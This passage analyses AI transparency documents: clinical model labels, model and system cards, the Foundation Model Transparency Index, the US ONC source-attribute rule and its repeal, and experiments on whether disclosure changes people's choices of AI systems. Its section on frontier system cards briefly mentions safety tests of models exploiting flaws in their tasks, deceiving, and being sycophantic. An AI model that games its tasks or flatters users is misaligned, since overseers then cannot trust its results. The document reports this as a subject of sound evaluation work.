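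The label that came out of this experience fits on one page and resembles the panel on a medicine packet. It gives the model's name, version and location, a summary, how it calculates its score, its performance, directions for use, and warnings. The example label, for a sepsis model, includes three warnings that a nurse can follow without knowing any statistics. Clinicians are told not to use the model after a patient's first episode of sepsis, not to use it in intensive care without further evaluation, and not to let it assign treatment automatically.

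Each hospital that adopts the model also needs a new label with results from its own patients. Somebody therefore has to test the model at every site, and a provider's general document cannot replace that work. Sendak and colleagues offered the label as a draft that still needed rigorous testing.

*SMART* (Lohachab, Jung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more elaborate clinical card with seven sections. Its most useful feature is that it separates the performance a developer claims from the performance an evaluation has confirmed. These can differ widely, as when Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model and an independent evaluation found 0.63. In the example SMART card, for a model that predicts flare-ups of chronic lung disease, all four performance figures are claims and the validated results are still pending. These figures are illustrative, but a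 buyer reading such a card would know that nobody had confirmed them.

SMART also records each change to a card on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter afterwards. A provider then can't quietly rewrite an old claim, but the ledger doesn't ensure that the claim was true.

### Intended and measured behaviour

System cards for frontier models, the most capable general models, are much longer and cover different topics. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, compared the documentation of five such models. OpenAI's material on GPT-5 had the most extensive sections on safety tests, which covered attacks by outside testers, biological and cybersecurity risks, deception, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Anthropic's material on Claude 4.5 covered how the model behaves when it acts on its own, its attempts to exploit flaws in its tasks,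 and its welfare. Little of this would help a hospital find out how accurately either model summarises a patient's notes.

A behaviour specification is a published statement of how a model is meant to behave, and it contains no test results. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, directs the company's models not to be sycophantic, while the GPT-5 system card reports the results of OpenAI's tests for sycophancy. The instruction is a goal that a model can fail to meet, whereas the test result is a factual claim about one model under test conditions and can be wrong if the test was poor.

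A deployer that reads a specification as a description of how the model actually behaves will expect too much of the model. The specification is still useful, particularly when the model does something unexpected. If a clinic's chatbot refuses to discuss drug doses, the specification may show whether the provider intends the refusal and whether the clinic can change it through its own instructions to the model. A system card may show how often the model refused harmless requests in tests, but the clinic would still have to count how often the chatbot refuses its own patients.

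Companies are more willing to publish their intentions than their results. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of large models on 100 indicators of disclosure. On average, the companies met 67% of the indicators on model behaviour policy and 32% of those on risks. xAI, the developer of Grok, met three of the four on behaviour policy and none of the five on risks. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their models' risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that results on capabilities help to sell a model, whereas results on risks could invite lawsuits. Publishing a behaviour policy is probably also safer for a company than publishing a measured failure rate.

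### Which sections are missing

Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, labels each model's description file a "model card". Bhat, Coursey and colleagues note in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (2023) that the site does not check what the file contains. They examined cards by hand and found that most development teams used the name without providing the information a model card is meant to contain.

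In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed all 32,111 cards on the site in October 2022. Only 43% of the models had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. They used an automated keyword search to determine which sections each card contained.

| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
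| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually recorded how they had made a model but not how well it worked or where it failed. The count also overstates what they disclosed, because a section can contain very little. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, model-building software had apparently generated 542 from a template. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained disclaimers such as "not intended for production". Such a disclaimer may protect the developer, but it doesn't help a deployer work out which cases the model gets wrong.

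Those figures are four years old, and popular models now nearly always have a card. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) found one for 993 of the top 1,000 models on Hugging Face. Only 231 of the cards were in English and had at least 1,000 words of description. Word count is a weak measure of quality, since a good card of the one or two pages that Mitchell and colleagues wanted could easily have fewer than 1,000 words.

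Toma and colleagues also had a language model write cards for 48 models, using the models' papers and files. Just over half of the cards were entirely correct, and most errors in the rest were minor. The generated text differed more from the developers' own in sections that require judgement, such as caveats and recommendations. Automation can therefore fill many blank sections with little effort, but it cannot supply results for tests that nobody ran, and it is less reliable for the warnings a deployer most needs.

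Even good model cards omit a lot. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew up 43 requirements for model documentation from ethics guidelines, documentation templates and existing cards, then checked ten cards against them. Five cards that earlier studies had praised covered 13 of the requirements between them, and five for models then trending on Hugging Face covered 11. All ten had some information on the quality of the data, the training or the results, but none covered how the model's predictions could be explained or how a person could override them. Ten cards is a small sample, but the five praised ones should have been more complete than most.

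Some of the gaps come from the template. By the same count, the original proposal for model cards covers only 20 of the 43 requirements, so a developer could complete every section and still miss more than half.

Mamirov and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate set of 100 Hugging Face cards. More than 90% gave the model's architecture, its evaluation metrics and the computing power it needs. About 60% mentioned out-of-scope uses, and about 20% mentioned interpretability. The figure for evaluation is much higher than the 15% that Liang and colleagues found, but this does not establish a trend, because the two studies chose their cards differently and had different tests for whether a topic was present. The cards in the newer study had 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information, so a buyer comparing two models may have to search for the same fact under different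 headings.

Large companies' mean score in the 2025 Transparency Index was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the fall is due to tougher questions, as Wan and colleagues kept only nine indicators unchanged. The companies also cooperated less, with 30% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

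Companies disclosed the least about training data, meeting 15% of the indicators on its size, composition and availability. They met about a quarter of the indicators on computing power and on how people use the models. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, met none of the indicators on basic model information, such as size and architecture. But all 13 published their terms of use, a log of changes, and lists of permitted and prohibited uses. IBM scored 95, so commercial companies can evidently disclose far more than most do.

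A deployer can do without much of the missing information. Water consumption and an organisation chart both count towards the score, but neither would help a hospital choose a model. However, every buyer should be concerned that no company adequately disclosed train-test overlap, the extent to which the questions used to test a model were also in its training data. A model may do well on questions it has already seen without being able to answer new ones, so without a figure for the overlap, a buyer can't tell how much of a high test score will carry over to new cases.

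Completeness scores also depend heavily on what the auditors count. xAI tied for last place in the index with 14 points out of 100, but it was among the leaders in an audit by Mamirov and colleagues, with about 80%. That audit covered different models, used language models to do the grading, and gave 45% of the weight to safety tests and critical risks. The index covers many other subjects, such as data and computing power. A deployer would do better to list the few facts it needs and look for those than to rely on either total.

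### How a correct figure can mislead

A transparency document can be complete and accurate and still lead a deployer to the wrong conclusion. Suppose an alert for some condition has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the patients who have the condition, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it does not flag 90% of the patients who don't. Two hospitals buy it. The condition affects 10% of patients in hospital A and 2% in hospital B. The results for every 1,000 patients are as follows.

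| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms (80% of these patients) | 80 | 16 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of these patients) | 90 | 98 |
| Total alarms | 170 | 114 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 80/170 = 47% | 16/114 = 14% |

The last row is the positive predictive value. With prevalence standing for the share of patients who have the condition, the general formula is:

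positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

About one in seven alarms at hospital B is right, though a manager there who reads "90% specificity" might expect nine in ten. The staff will handle two thirds as many alarms as those at hospital A and find one fifth as many patients with the condition. For 47% of its alarms to be right, as at hospital A, hospital B would need an alert with a specificity of about 98%. The absence of an alarm is more reassuring at hospital B, where about 0.5% of patients who trigger no alarm have the condition, compared with 2.4% at hospital A.

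Hospital B could have worked all this out before buying if the document had given sensitivity and specificity together with:

- the threshold at which the provider measured them;
- the provider's definition of the condition, and whether it counted patients, hospital stays or individual predictions;
- the share of test patients who had the condition;
- a small table of positive predictive values at different prevalences, so that nobody has to use the formula.

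The hospital has to supply its own prevalence, counted in the same way.

Reporting the positive predictive value instead of sensitivity and specificity would not solve the problem, because a hospital that knows only that 47% of alarms were right in the provider's test cannot convert that figure to its own patients. It also needs the sensitivity and prevalence in that test. With all three, it can calculate the specificity. AUROC is even less useful, as the Epic results showed. The example SMART card reports an AUROC and three other measures of a risk score, but no sensitivity or specificity at a stated threshold, so a hospital could not use those figures for this calculation.

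The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same from one hospital to the next, but they often change, as they did with Epic's model. The result is a first estimate that can rule out a plainly unsuitable alert, and a silent trial on the hospital's own patients should follow.

Test scores for language models can mislead in a similar way, because a reported score may come from any of several versions of a test. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) cite a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH", a well-known set of mathematics problems. They trace the score to one leaderboard's result on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. The claim is accurate, but a reader could easily think it covers the whole set.

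One project collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric, the reports lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template. Where developers and outsiders had both reported the same kind of result, the outsiders had provided 16.6% of these details and the developers none.

Readers also rarely have a second result to compare. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Differences in test settings could explain many of these disagreements, but without the missing details a deployer can't tell which test was run under conditions closest to its own.

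### Models without a fixed use, and products with many parts

A sepsis alert has a single purpose, so its provider can state what counts as an error and measure how often errors occur. The provider of a general-purpose model cannot list everything that customers will do with it. The choice of groups, metrics and test data in a model card follows from the intended use, so those sections tend to become vague when the use is not definite. Earlier editions of the Transparency Index gave credit for descriptions as broad as "text generation". The 2025 edition instead scored companies on whether they disclosed the capabilities they had specifically trained the model to have, and seven of the 13 did.

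All 13 companies provide a list of prohibited uses. It shows a deployer which uses would break the contract, but not whether the model does a permitted job well. An employer might learn from such a list that it may use a model to summarise job applications, without learning how often the summaries omit a qualification.

The deployer therefore has to do much of the evaluation that a model card would otherwise report. The employer would define the task, decide what counts as a serious error, choose the groups of applicants to compare, and run the model on past applications that people have read carefully. The sample has to be large. If the employer checks 100 summaries and finds no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, because a model with that rate would produce 100 summaries without a serious error about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With 5,000 applications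 a year, a 3% rate would affect 150 people. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the employer would have to check about 3,000 summaries and find no serious errors.

Such a test applies only to the model version and instructions that the employer used. Six of the companies in the index, including Amazon and Meta, did not disclose how they number and retire versions. Their customers may struggle to tell whether they are still running the version they tested, or which version a model card describes.

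Mamirov and colleagues observe that when a product assembled from several models and tools fails, the relevant information is scattered across many documents and repositories. Collecting all the documents would not be enough, because the performance of the parts doesn't determine how the whole product performs.

A hiring tool might use one model to extract text from CVs, another to match the text to the job, and a third to write a summary for the recruiter. In this example, each model does its own step correctly for 95% of applicants, and an error at any step spoils the result. The tool is right for about 86% of applicants if the errors are independent (0.95³), 95% if the models always fail on the same applicants, and 85% if no two models fail on the same applicant. A deployer could not tell which case applied from three model cards that each reported 95%. The real figure could also fall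 outside this range, because each provider probably tested its model on clean inputs, whereas the matching model in the finished product receives the extraction model's output, including its mistakes.

Transparency documents can miss risks that arise only when a deployer combines systems. A language model can draft a bad rejection letter, and an email program can send a letter to the wrong address. If an employer connects the two, the combined tool can reject the wrong applicant before anyone has read the letter. Neither provider had a reason to document that failure. A system card has the same limit when a deployer uses the model with its own instructions, data and filters, because the provider tested a different configuration.

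An adequate document for an assembled product would list the parts with their versions and suppliers, give test results for the whole product, describe what happens when one part fails, and specify which changes require a new test. Templates for documenting whole systems exist, and Puhlfürß and colleagues describe IBM's fact sheets as one. These cover 24 of their 43 requirements, slightly more than the original model card. But only the company that assembled the product can fill in such a template, such as a bank that connects a language model to its own customer records and lending rules.

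## Do the people who use AI systems read the documents?

Even a complete document can improve a decision only if someone involved in that decision reads it. In January 2025 the US government began requiring documents about AI tools in the software that hospitals use for patients' records. In October 2026 it finalised a rule that ends the requirement, partly because it had found no public evidence that anyone had used the documents.

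### What the American rule required

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), sets the conditions for certifying health record software. Certification is voluntary, but HHS (2023) reported that certified software supported the care given by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

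HTI-1, a rule that HHS finalised in December 2023, required developers of predictive tools such as sepsis alerts to make 31 facts about each tool available in plain language from January 2025. The rule calls these facts source attributes, and most people in the dispute call them a model card. HHS wanted clinical users to have the same basic information about every algorithm so that they could judge whether it was fair, valid, safe and suited to their patients. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on the dispute, the facts include who built and paid for the tool, its intended use and patients, known risks, training data and performance, and the plans for monitoring it. Developers also had to manage the risks of these tools.

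The requirement had three limits that affect how much use anyone should have expected. One was that it covered only tools that the developer supplied as part of its record software, so a hospital that bought a sepsis alert separately from another company could not count on receiving the same information.

Under the criterion in ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025), the software could also indicate that information was not available for 11 of the 31 attributes. These cover how and by whom the tool was tested on outside data, the results of those tests, any studies of its effect on patients, its results on the hospital's own data, and the schedule for updates. A hospital choosing a tool needs these facts most. A buyer who sees that no outside test results exist still learns something important, but a developer could comply with a card that had no information on any of the 11.

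The software only had to give access to "a limited set of identified users". In December 2024, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* advised clinicians to say "show me the source attributes!" to their managers and software developers. A nurse who never asked might not have known the information existed.

### Why the government withdrew it

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the requirement, partly for political reasons. President Trump had revoked the executive orders on AI safety and racial equity that HTI-1 cited, and had told agencies to review rules that might hold back American AI. ONC's other reasons were about whether the documents worked.

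Software developers had told ONC that most clinical users lacked the time or technical background to engage with source attributes while caring for patients. ONC added that it had no public evidence "indicating that a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. It also had no public evidence that the requirement had led hospitals to remove deficient algorithms or test algorithms on their own data. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would help hospitals decide whether to adopt or use a tool.

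In HTI-1, ONC had estimated that better-informed hospitals would choose more sensitive sepsis models, which could save up to 3 billion dollars over ten years. It now wrote that hospitals were not realising the benefits it had forecast. It also accepted the developers' complaints that the requirement burdened innovation and did not apply to many other technology companies selling similar tools.

ONC released the final rule, HTI-5, on 26 October 2026. Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, reports that the rule removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven. The rule keeps the criterion on predictive tools but reduces it. From 28 December, developers will no longer have to display source attributes, keep them up to date, or meet the programme's requirements for managing the tools' risks.

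According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC said in the final rule that clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34* (Gayed, 2026), an investor newsletter that welcomed the change, adds that ONC had not seen benefits that justified the cost. Neither account includes a count of how often anyone opened a card.

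HHS expects the rule to save 1.55 billion dollars. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that this is the present value of about 108 million dollars a year, continuing indefinitely. The estimate covers all the changes in the rule together, so we cannot tell from it whether the source attributes cost more than they were worth.

### How strong was the case for removal?

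ONC's proposal cites an April 2025 letter from the EHR Association for the claim that clinicians had no time for the documents. The association represents developers of health record software, who had an interest in the outcome because they bore the cost of the requirement. It wrote the letter less than four months after the requirement took effect. Developers know how their customers use their products, so their account deserves some weight, but it should have prompted ONC to collect data. After the final rule came out, the EHR Association (2026) was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations.

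The lack of public evidence only weakly supports the claim that nobody used the attributes. A hospital committee that reads about a tool and decides not to switch it on has no reason to publish that decision. Suppose an observer initially thought it equally likely that such committees often used the attributes and that they hardly ever did. If frequent use had a 30% chance of producing a public report within the year, and rare use a 5% chance, finding no report should lower the observer's probability of frequent use only from 50% to 42% (0.5 × 0.70 / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.42). These chances are invented, but the absence of reports is strong evidence only if use would normally have become public.

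ONC had better evidence for other parts of its proposal. To support dropping a criterion for reconciling patients' medication lists, it cited usage figures from three large developers. Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications, for example, and clinicians using Oracle Health's software were rejecting 2.69 million outside medication entries a month. ONC gave no such figures for source attributes. A report from Epic that nobody at its customers' hospitals had opened an attribute in a year would have been a far stronger argument than an absence of publications.

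ONC also judged a ten-year forecast on a short period, publishing its proposal less than a year after the requirement began. Many hospitals had chosen their record software and its sepsis alert long before 2025, so they would not have faced a decision that the attributes could affect. Hospitals that did compare tools might have needed months to test them.

However, supporters of the requirement had no measured benefit to cite either. The 3 billion dollars was a forecast that assumed, without proof, that hospitals would read the attributes, choose more sensitive models because of them, and treat patients earlier as a result. The government required the documents nationwide without first arranging to measure whether any of this happened. It could have randomly chosen half of a group of hospitals, sent the attributes to their purchasing committees before each decision, and compared how often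 the two halves tested, rejected or reconfigured a tool.

The California Department of Justice (2026) made the most detailed case for keeping the requirement. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, had opened an inquiry in August 2022 into how hospitals dealt with racial bias in commercial decision tools. Many hospitals reported relying on the vendor's own assessment that its tools were ethical and unbiased. They generally could not see how the vendor had modelled its data, and said important information was often proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced or worsened bias.

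This is good evidence that hospitals lacked information. It is a weaker answer to ONC, because the inquiry began more than two years before the requirement took effect, and hospitals that want information may not use it. In his letter, Bonta does not name a hospital that changed a decision after reading a source attribute, or give the number of hospitals that answered the inquiry.

Bonta also argued that if providers found the cards hard to use, ONC should improve them instead of abolishing them. This is partly persuasive, because the rule's design may have kept use low. Many staff may not have been able to see the attributes, and developers could leave out the most useful ones. But the argument depends on more people reading the cards if they were better, which nobody had tested.

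### Who is supposed to read them?

Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of commenters opposed the removal. Some argued that ONC was considering the wrong readers, because the cards were mainly for a hospital's governance, procurement and safety teams. ONC's claim that it had no evidence of use included administrators, but its explanation, that people lack time during care, applies only to bedside staff.

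Software licence agreements give a baseline for how rarely people open documents of this kind. In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those spent too little time on it to have read more than a small part. Because the licence was a click or two away, Bakos and colleagues concluded that the main obstacle was the effort of reading and understanding it, not the effort of finding it.

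That conclusion probably applies to a nurse on a ward. Like the shopper, the nurse is busy with something else and cannot change the terms. The nurse has even less reason to read, because the hospital has already chosen the product. If so, moving a document from a website to a button in the patient's record would do little to get more nurses to read it.

It applies less well to a hospital's buyers. They are paid to compare products, the contract may be large, and they can ask for changes before they sign. They also have a legal reason to read the documents, because the federal rule against discrimination requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use factors such as race, sex or age. Bonta argued that this is much harder without model cards. We should therefore expect professional buyers to open such documents far more often than one time in five hundred,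 though we don't know how much more often. The Californian hospitals' acceptance of their vendors' assurances suggests that buyers with expertise and money at stake don't always check carefully. Some of those hospitals may have been unable to check, though, because the vendors kept the details secret.

A very low reading rate can be enough if the people making the decision read the document. For example, a hospital might have 2,000 clinicians and a separate committee of five that decides which AI tools to buy. If only the committee reads the document, the reading rate is 5 in 2,005, or about 0.25%. This is close to the rate among the software shoppers, yet everyone who decides on the purchase is informed. The rate would be the same if five nurses read the document instead, but the committee would then be uninformed. A more useful measure is the share of decisions in which at least one person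 with the power to change the outcome had read the relevant part.

This argument applies only to the purchase and, if the same committee handles it, the configuration. It extends to a warning meant for the nurse, such as the one about scores in the first hour of care, only if the committee builds that warning into the software or the ward's routine.

Documents can also be useful long after anyone first reads them. Nonalgorithmic argues that the attributes gave hospitals a record they could use to compare a tool's later behaviour with the vendor's promises. To show why such checks matter, it cites a pilot in which Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, uses AI to help decide in advance whether to pay for treatments. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after human clinical review. Reviewers therefore approved more than half of the requests that the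 AI had not (22 of every 38). The vendors are paid partly from the savings on denials, and a source attribute on funding is meant to reveal roughly this kind of interest. But the approval figures came from records of the system in use, so no document written before launch could have contained them.

Once the requirement ends, hospitals can still ask for the same facts in their contracts. Nonalgorithmic recommends requiring all 31 attributes in the purchase agreement and again with every update. A large hospital group may get them, but smaller ones have less power to insist. ONC took that problem seriously elsewhere in the same rule. Gayed reports that ONC had planned to remove all 13 criteria on privacy and security, but kept them after most commenters objected. Small and rural providers were especially worried that they lacked the bargaining power to get these features into a contract. The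 same worry applies to information about AI. ONC could reply that hospitals plainly use security features, whereas it had seen no sign that they used the attributes, but nobody collected evidence on whether they did.

### What clinicians say they want to know, and when

Clinicians say they want information about AI tools. In *"Hello AI"*, Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions about prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted general facts about the system at the outset: its known strengths and weaknesses, what its designers had optimised it to do, and its "point of view", such as whether it tended to be strict or lenient in borderline cases. They compared this to knowing a colleague's habits before asking for a second opinion.

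Most of this information is for people who are starting to use a system. A pathologist who knows that a tool tends to grade tumours severely can allow for that in every later case without reopening the document. The source attributes covered intended use and known limitations but had no separate entry for a tool's tendencies in borderline cases. They were also designed for people to consult when they wished, and new users were never required to see them. Few clinicians would look them up during care, even if they would have welcomed the same facts during training.

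The interviews are a limited guide to behaviour. They took place in a laboratory, with specialists who had agreed to talk about AI, and pathologists usually have more time for each case than a nurse answering an alert. The participants could also say that a fact would be useful without having to take time from other work to read about it.

The same problem affects a survey that Bonta cites as evidence of demand. In March 2025, the Coalition for Health AI received more than 150 responses from its members, and about 90% rated transparency about AI as important. Respondents particularly supported public disclosure of limitations and risks, and tests for bias in real use. The coalition includes technology companies, academics and consultants as well as hospitals and other health systems, and people who join such a group are more likely than others to care about transparency. The survey could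 have produced this result even if hardly anyone opened the attributes.

Some health systems have adopted documents voluntarily, which is a stronger sign of demand than a survey answer because taking part requires some effort. Bonta reports that the coalition deployed its own model cards in 36 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial. This does not establish how many people at those organisations read the cards, or whether the cards affected what the organisations bought.

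Even a widely read card could not have supplied everything clinicians need. The 31 attributes describe the tool, not the patient, so a nurse could not learn from them during care that a patient's blood count is still missing. A one-page label such as Model Facts is easier to absorb but has the same limit.

### Downloads are a poor substitute for reading

Researchers who cannot observe whether people read a document sometimes measure a later action instead. In an experiment on Hugging Face, Liang and colleagues wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, then tracked their downloads. Adding a card was moderately correlated with an increase in weekly downloads.

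Measuring downloads after new cards were added is more direct than asking people whether they value documentation, because it measures what people did. If the cards caused the increase, developers have a reason to write them. But the increase doesn't show that anyone read the cards carefully. A longer page may be easier to find in a search, and a model with a tidy page may look better maintained. Some people may have copied the sample code from the card and skipped the rest. Downloads also don't correspond to people, since one company's automated system can download the same model many times.

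A more serious problem with counting downloads is that a good card should sometimes reduce them. Suppose 1,000 people download a model each week, and 300 of them want it for a task it does badly. A new card that explains the model's limits puts off 200 of those 300 and attracts 100 new people whose task the model does well. Weekly downloads fall from 1,000 to 900, but the share of people whose task suits the model rises from 70% to 89% (800 of 900). A card that hid the limits and attracted 200 more unsuitable users would instead raise downloads to 1,200 and lower that share to 58%.

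Hugging Face is also an unusual setting. Downloading a model there is usually free, and a developer who dislikes it can try another the same day. A hospital that chooses the wrong sepsis alert may keep it for years, and the mistake could harm patients, so the hospital has more reason to read the documentation before choosing.

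## Does disclosed information change which AI system people choose?

Nobody knows how many people open transparency documents, but researchers can show people facts about AI systems as they choose between them and record what they do. In the most thorough such experiment, participants chose from a set of AI systems, some of them very bad, and the researchers varied how much participants could find out about each one.

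### A market with hidden lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described markets in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, or "lemons". Buyers will pay only for average quality, so sellers of good products leave and the average gets worse. For *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small AI market based on this idea and recruited 330 people online to use it.

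Each participant made 30 decisions, ten each on whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. They learned immediately whether the answer was right and earned 30 coins, worth about ten cents, if it was. The ten systems changed after every decision, so participants couldn't find a good one and keep using it.

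Good systems were right 90% of the time and lemons 15%, far worse than guessing. Three, six or nine of the ten systems were lemons, depending on the group. Participants did not know the number, but they knew it stayed the same throughout.

The groups also differed in what they could see by moving the cursor over a system:

- With no disclosure, they saw only its name.
- With accuracy only, they saw a test accuracy of about 65% or about 90%. Every good system had the higher figure, but so did a third of the lemons, which had done well in tests and did badly on the participants' cases.
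- With full disclosure, they also saw whether the system's training data was of high or low quality. Only good systems had both high accuracy and high-quality data, so participants could identify them with certainty.

Each of the first two conditions had versions with three, six and nine lemons, and 50 people took part in each version. Another 30 people had full disclosure with nine lemons, as a benchmark.

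The accuracy-only condition is the most realistic because it matches the position of a buyer who sees a high test score but no figure for train-test overlap.

### What the accuracy figure was worth

Erlei and colleagues compared participants with an ideal decision-maker who wants the most coins on average and updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. Based on earlier studies, they assumed that people get 55% of these decisions right unaided. Deciding unaided therefore earns an average of 16.5 coins per decision (0.55 × 30), compared with 27 when using a good system and 4.5 when using a lemon.

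In the market with six lemons and no information, a participant who delegates has a 40% chance of picking a good system and can expect 13.5 coins (0.4 × 27 + 0.6 × 4.5). That is three fewer than they could expect from deciding alone, so the ideal participant never delegates.

With accuracy figures, the participant can rule out the four lemons marked 65%. Six systems remain, of which four are good. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

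probability that a system marked 90% is good = (0.4 × 1) / (0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1/3) = 2/3

Delegating to one of these systems earns 19.5 coins on average (2/3 × 27 + 1/3 × 4.5), three more than deciding alone. The ideal participant now always delegates, although the figure is misleading for a third of the lemons.

The table shows this calculation for all three markets alongside what people did. The expected gains are calculated from the stated accuracies. The paper's values for the markets with three and nine lemons differ slightly, but not enough to change the best choice.

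| Lemons among the ten systems | Expected gain from delegating one decision, no disclosure | Expected gain, accuracy only | Decisions people delegated (both groups together) | Extra coins per ten decisions from seeing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | +3.75 | +7.7 | 60% | +36 |
| 6 | −3 | +3 | 48% | +24 |
| 9 | −9.75 | −6.4 | 33% | +8 (not statistically significant) |

Disclosing accuracy helped people avoid lemons (low-quality AI systems). Without this information, they picked lemons about as often as chance would predict. Disclosure cut the odds that a delegated decision went to a lemon by about 91% in the market with three lemons, 60% with six and 55% with nine. In the markets with three and six lemons, people gained roughly one more correct answer in every ten decisions (worth 36 and 24 coins respectively, at 30 coins per correct answer).

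Disclosing the accuracy figure did not make people delegate more. The clearest case is the market with six lemons, where the figure should have moved people from never delegating to always delegating, but people who saw it delegated at about the same rate as people who didn't. People used the figure to choose between systems but largely ignored it when deciding whether to use one.

Experience did not make up for missing information either. Participants had 30 rounds of immediate feedback but kept overestimating the number of lemons when there were three and underestimating it when there were six or nine. As a result, they delegated too little in the good market and too much in the bad one.

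With nine lemons, the accuracy figure was of little help even to an ideal reader. Four systems had the higher figure and three of them were lemons, so a participant who read the figures perfectly but still delegated would pick a lemon 75% of the time. The right response was to stop delegating. Erlei and colleagues suggest that the figures may also have become harder to interpret as ambiguous ones grew more common.

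### More detail, or more usable detail?

People with full disclosure almost never chose a lemon, and they earned 91 coins more per ten decisions than people with no disclosure in the same market. But they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions, although they could always find a system that was right 90% of the time. This cost them 147 coins on average, nearly a fifth of the roughly 810 (30 × 27) they would have earned by delegating everything.

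Risk aversion is an unlikely explanation. A cautious person should prefer a system that is right 90% of the time to their own judgement, which is right 55% of the time, because the system is better on average and more predictable. Participants' stated attitudes to risk also did not predict how much they delegated. Erlei and colleagues also suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust of AI, but they did not measure any of these. Some people may have found judging hotel reviews more interesting than clicking a button.

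Erlei and colleagues conclude that disclosure should aim to be actionable rather than complete. They point out that people who saw only accuracy in the market with three lemons did as well as people who saw full disclosure in the market with nine. This is weak evidence, because the first group had seven good systems to choose from and the second had one. The two kinds of disclosure can be compared fairly only in the market with nine lemons, where full disclosure was worth 91 coins and accuracy alone was worth 8.

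Full disclosure was also short, adding only the quality of the training data to a single number. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a 100-page system card is worse than a one-page summary. It does suggest that which facts are disclosed matters more than how many, and that the most valuable extra fact is one that distinguishes systems that look alike on the first fact. For a hospital comparing sepsis models with similar AUROCs, this might be a result from an outside evaluation.

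### A one-page card against a full report

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) tested length more directly in *Impact Assessment Card*. They wrote a full impact assessment report and a one-page card for each of two imaginary supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises customers' faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. The report and the card covered the same topics, including data, accuracy, risks, safeguards and benefits.

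The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the US public. Each used the card for one system and the report for the other, and wrote an email of 50 to 250 words recommending or opposing the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

| Group | Email rating, report | Email rating, card | Time taken, report | Time taken, card | Preferred the card |
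|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s | 70% |

The gain in quality is large, more than a full point on a five-point scale. Experts benefited at least as much as the public, which makes it harder to argue that professionals need the longer report. Emails written from the card also contained more arguments. Developers, for example, averaged 3.5 arguments with the card and 2.6 with the report.

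The ratings measured how well people justified a recommendation, and no recommendation counted as right or wrong. A participant could get full marks for a specific, well-organised email recommending a system that should not have been installed. The marking scheme also rewarded emails that covered risks and safeguards, which the card lists side by side, so following the card's layout would have raised a participant's marks. To test whether the card improves decisions, researchers could plant a serious flaw in one of the systems and count how many people reject that system.

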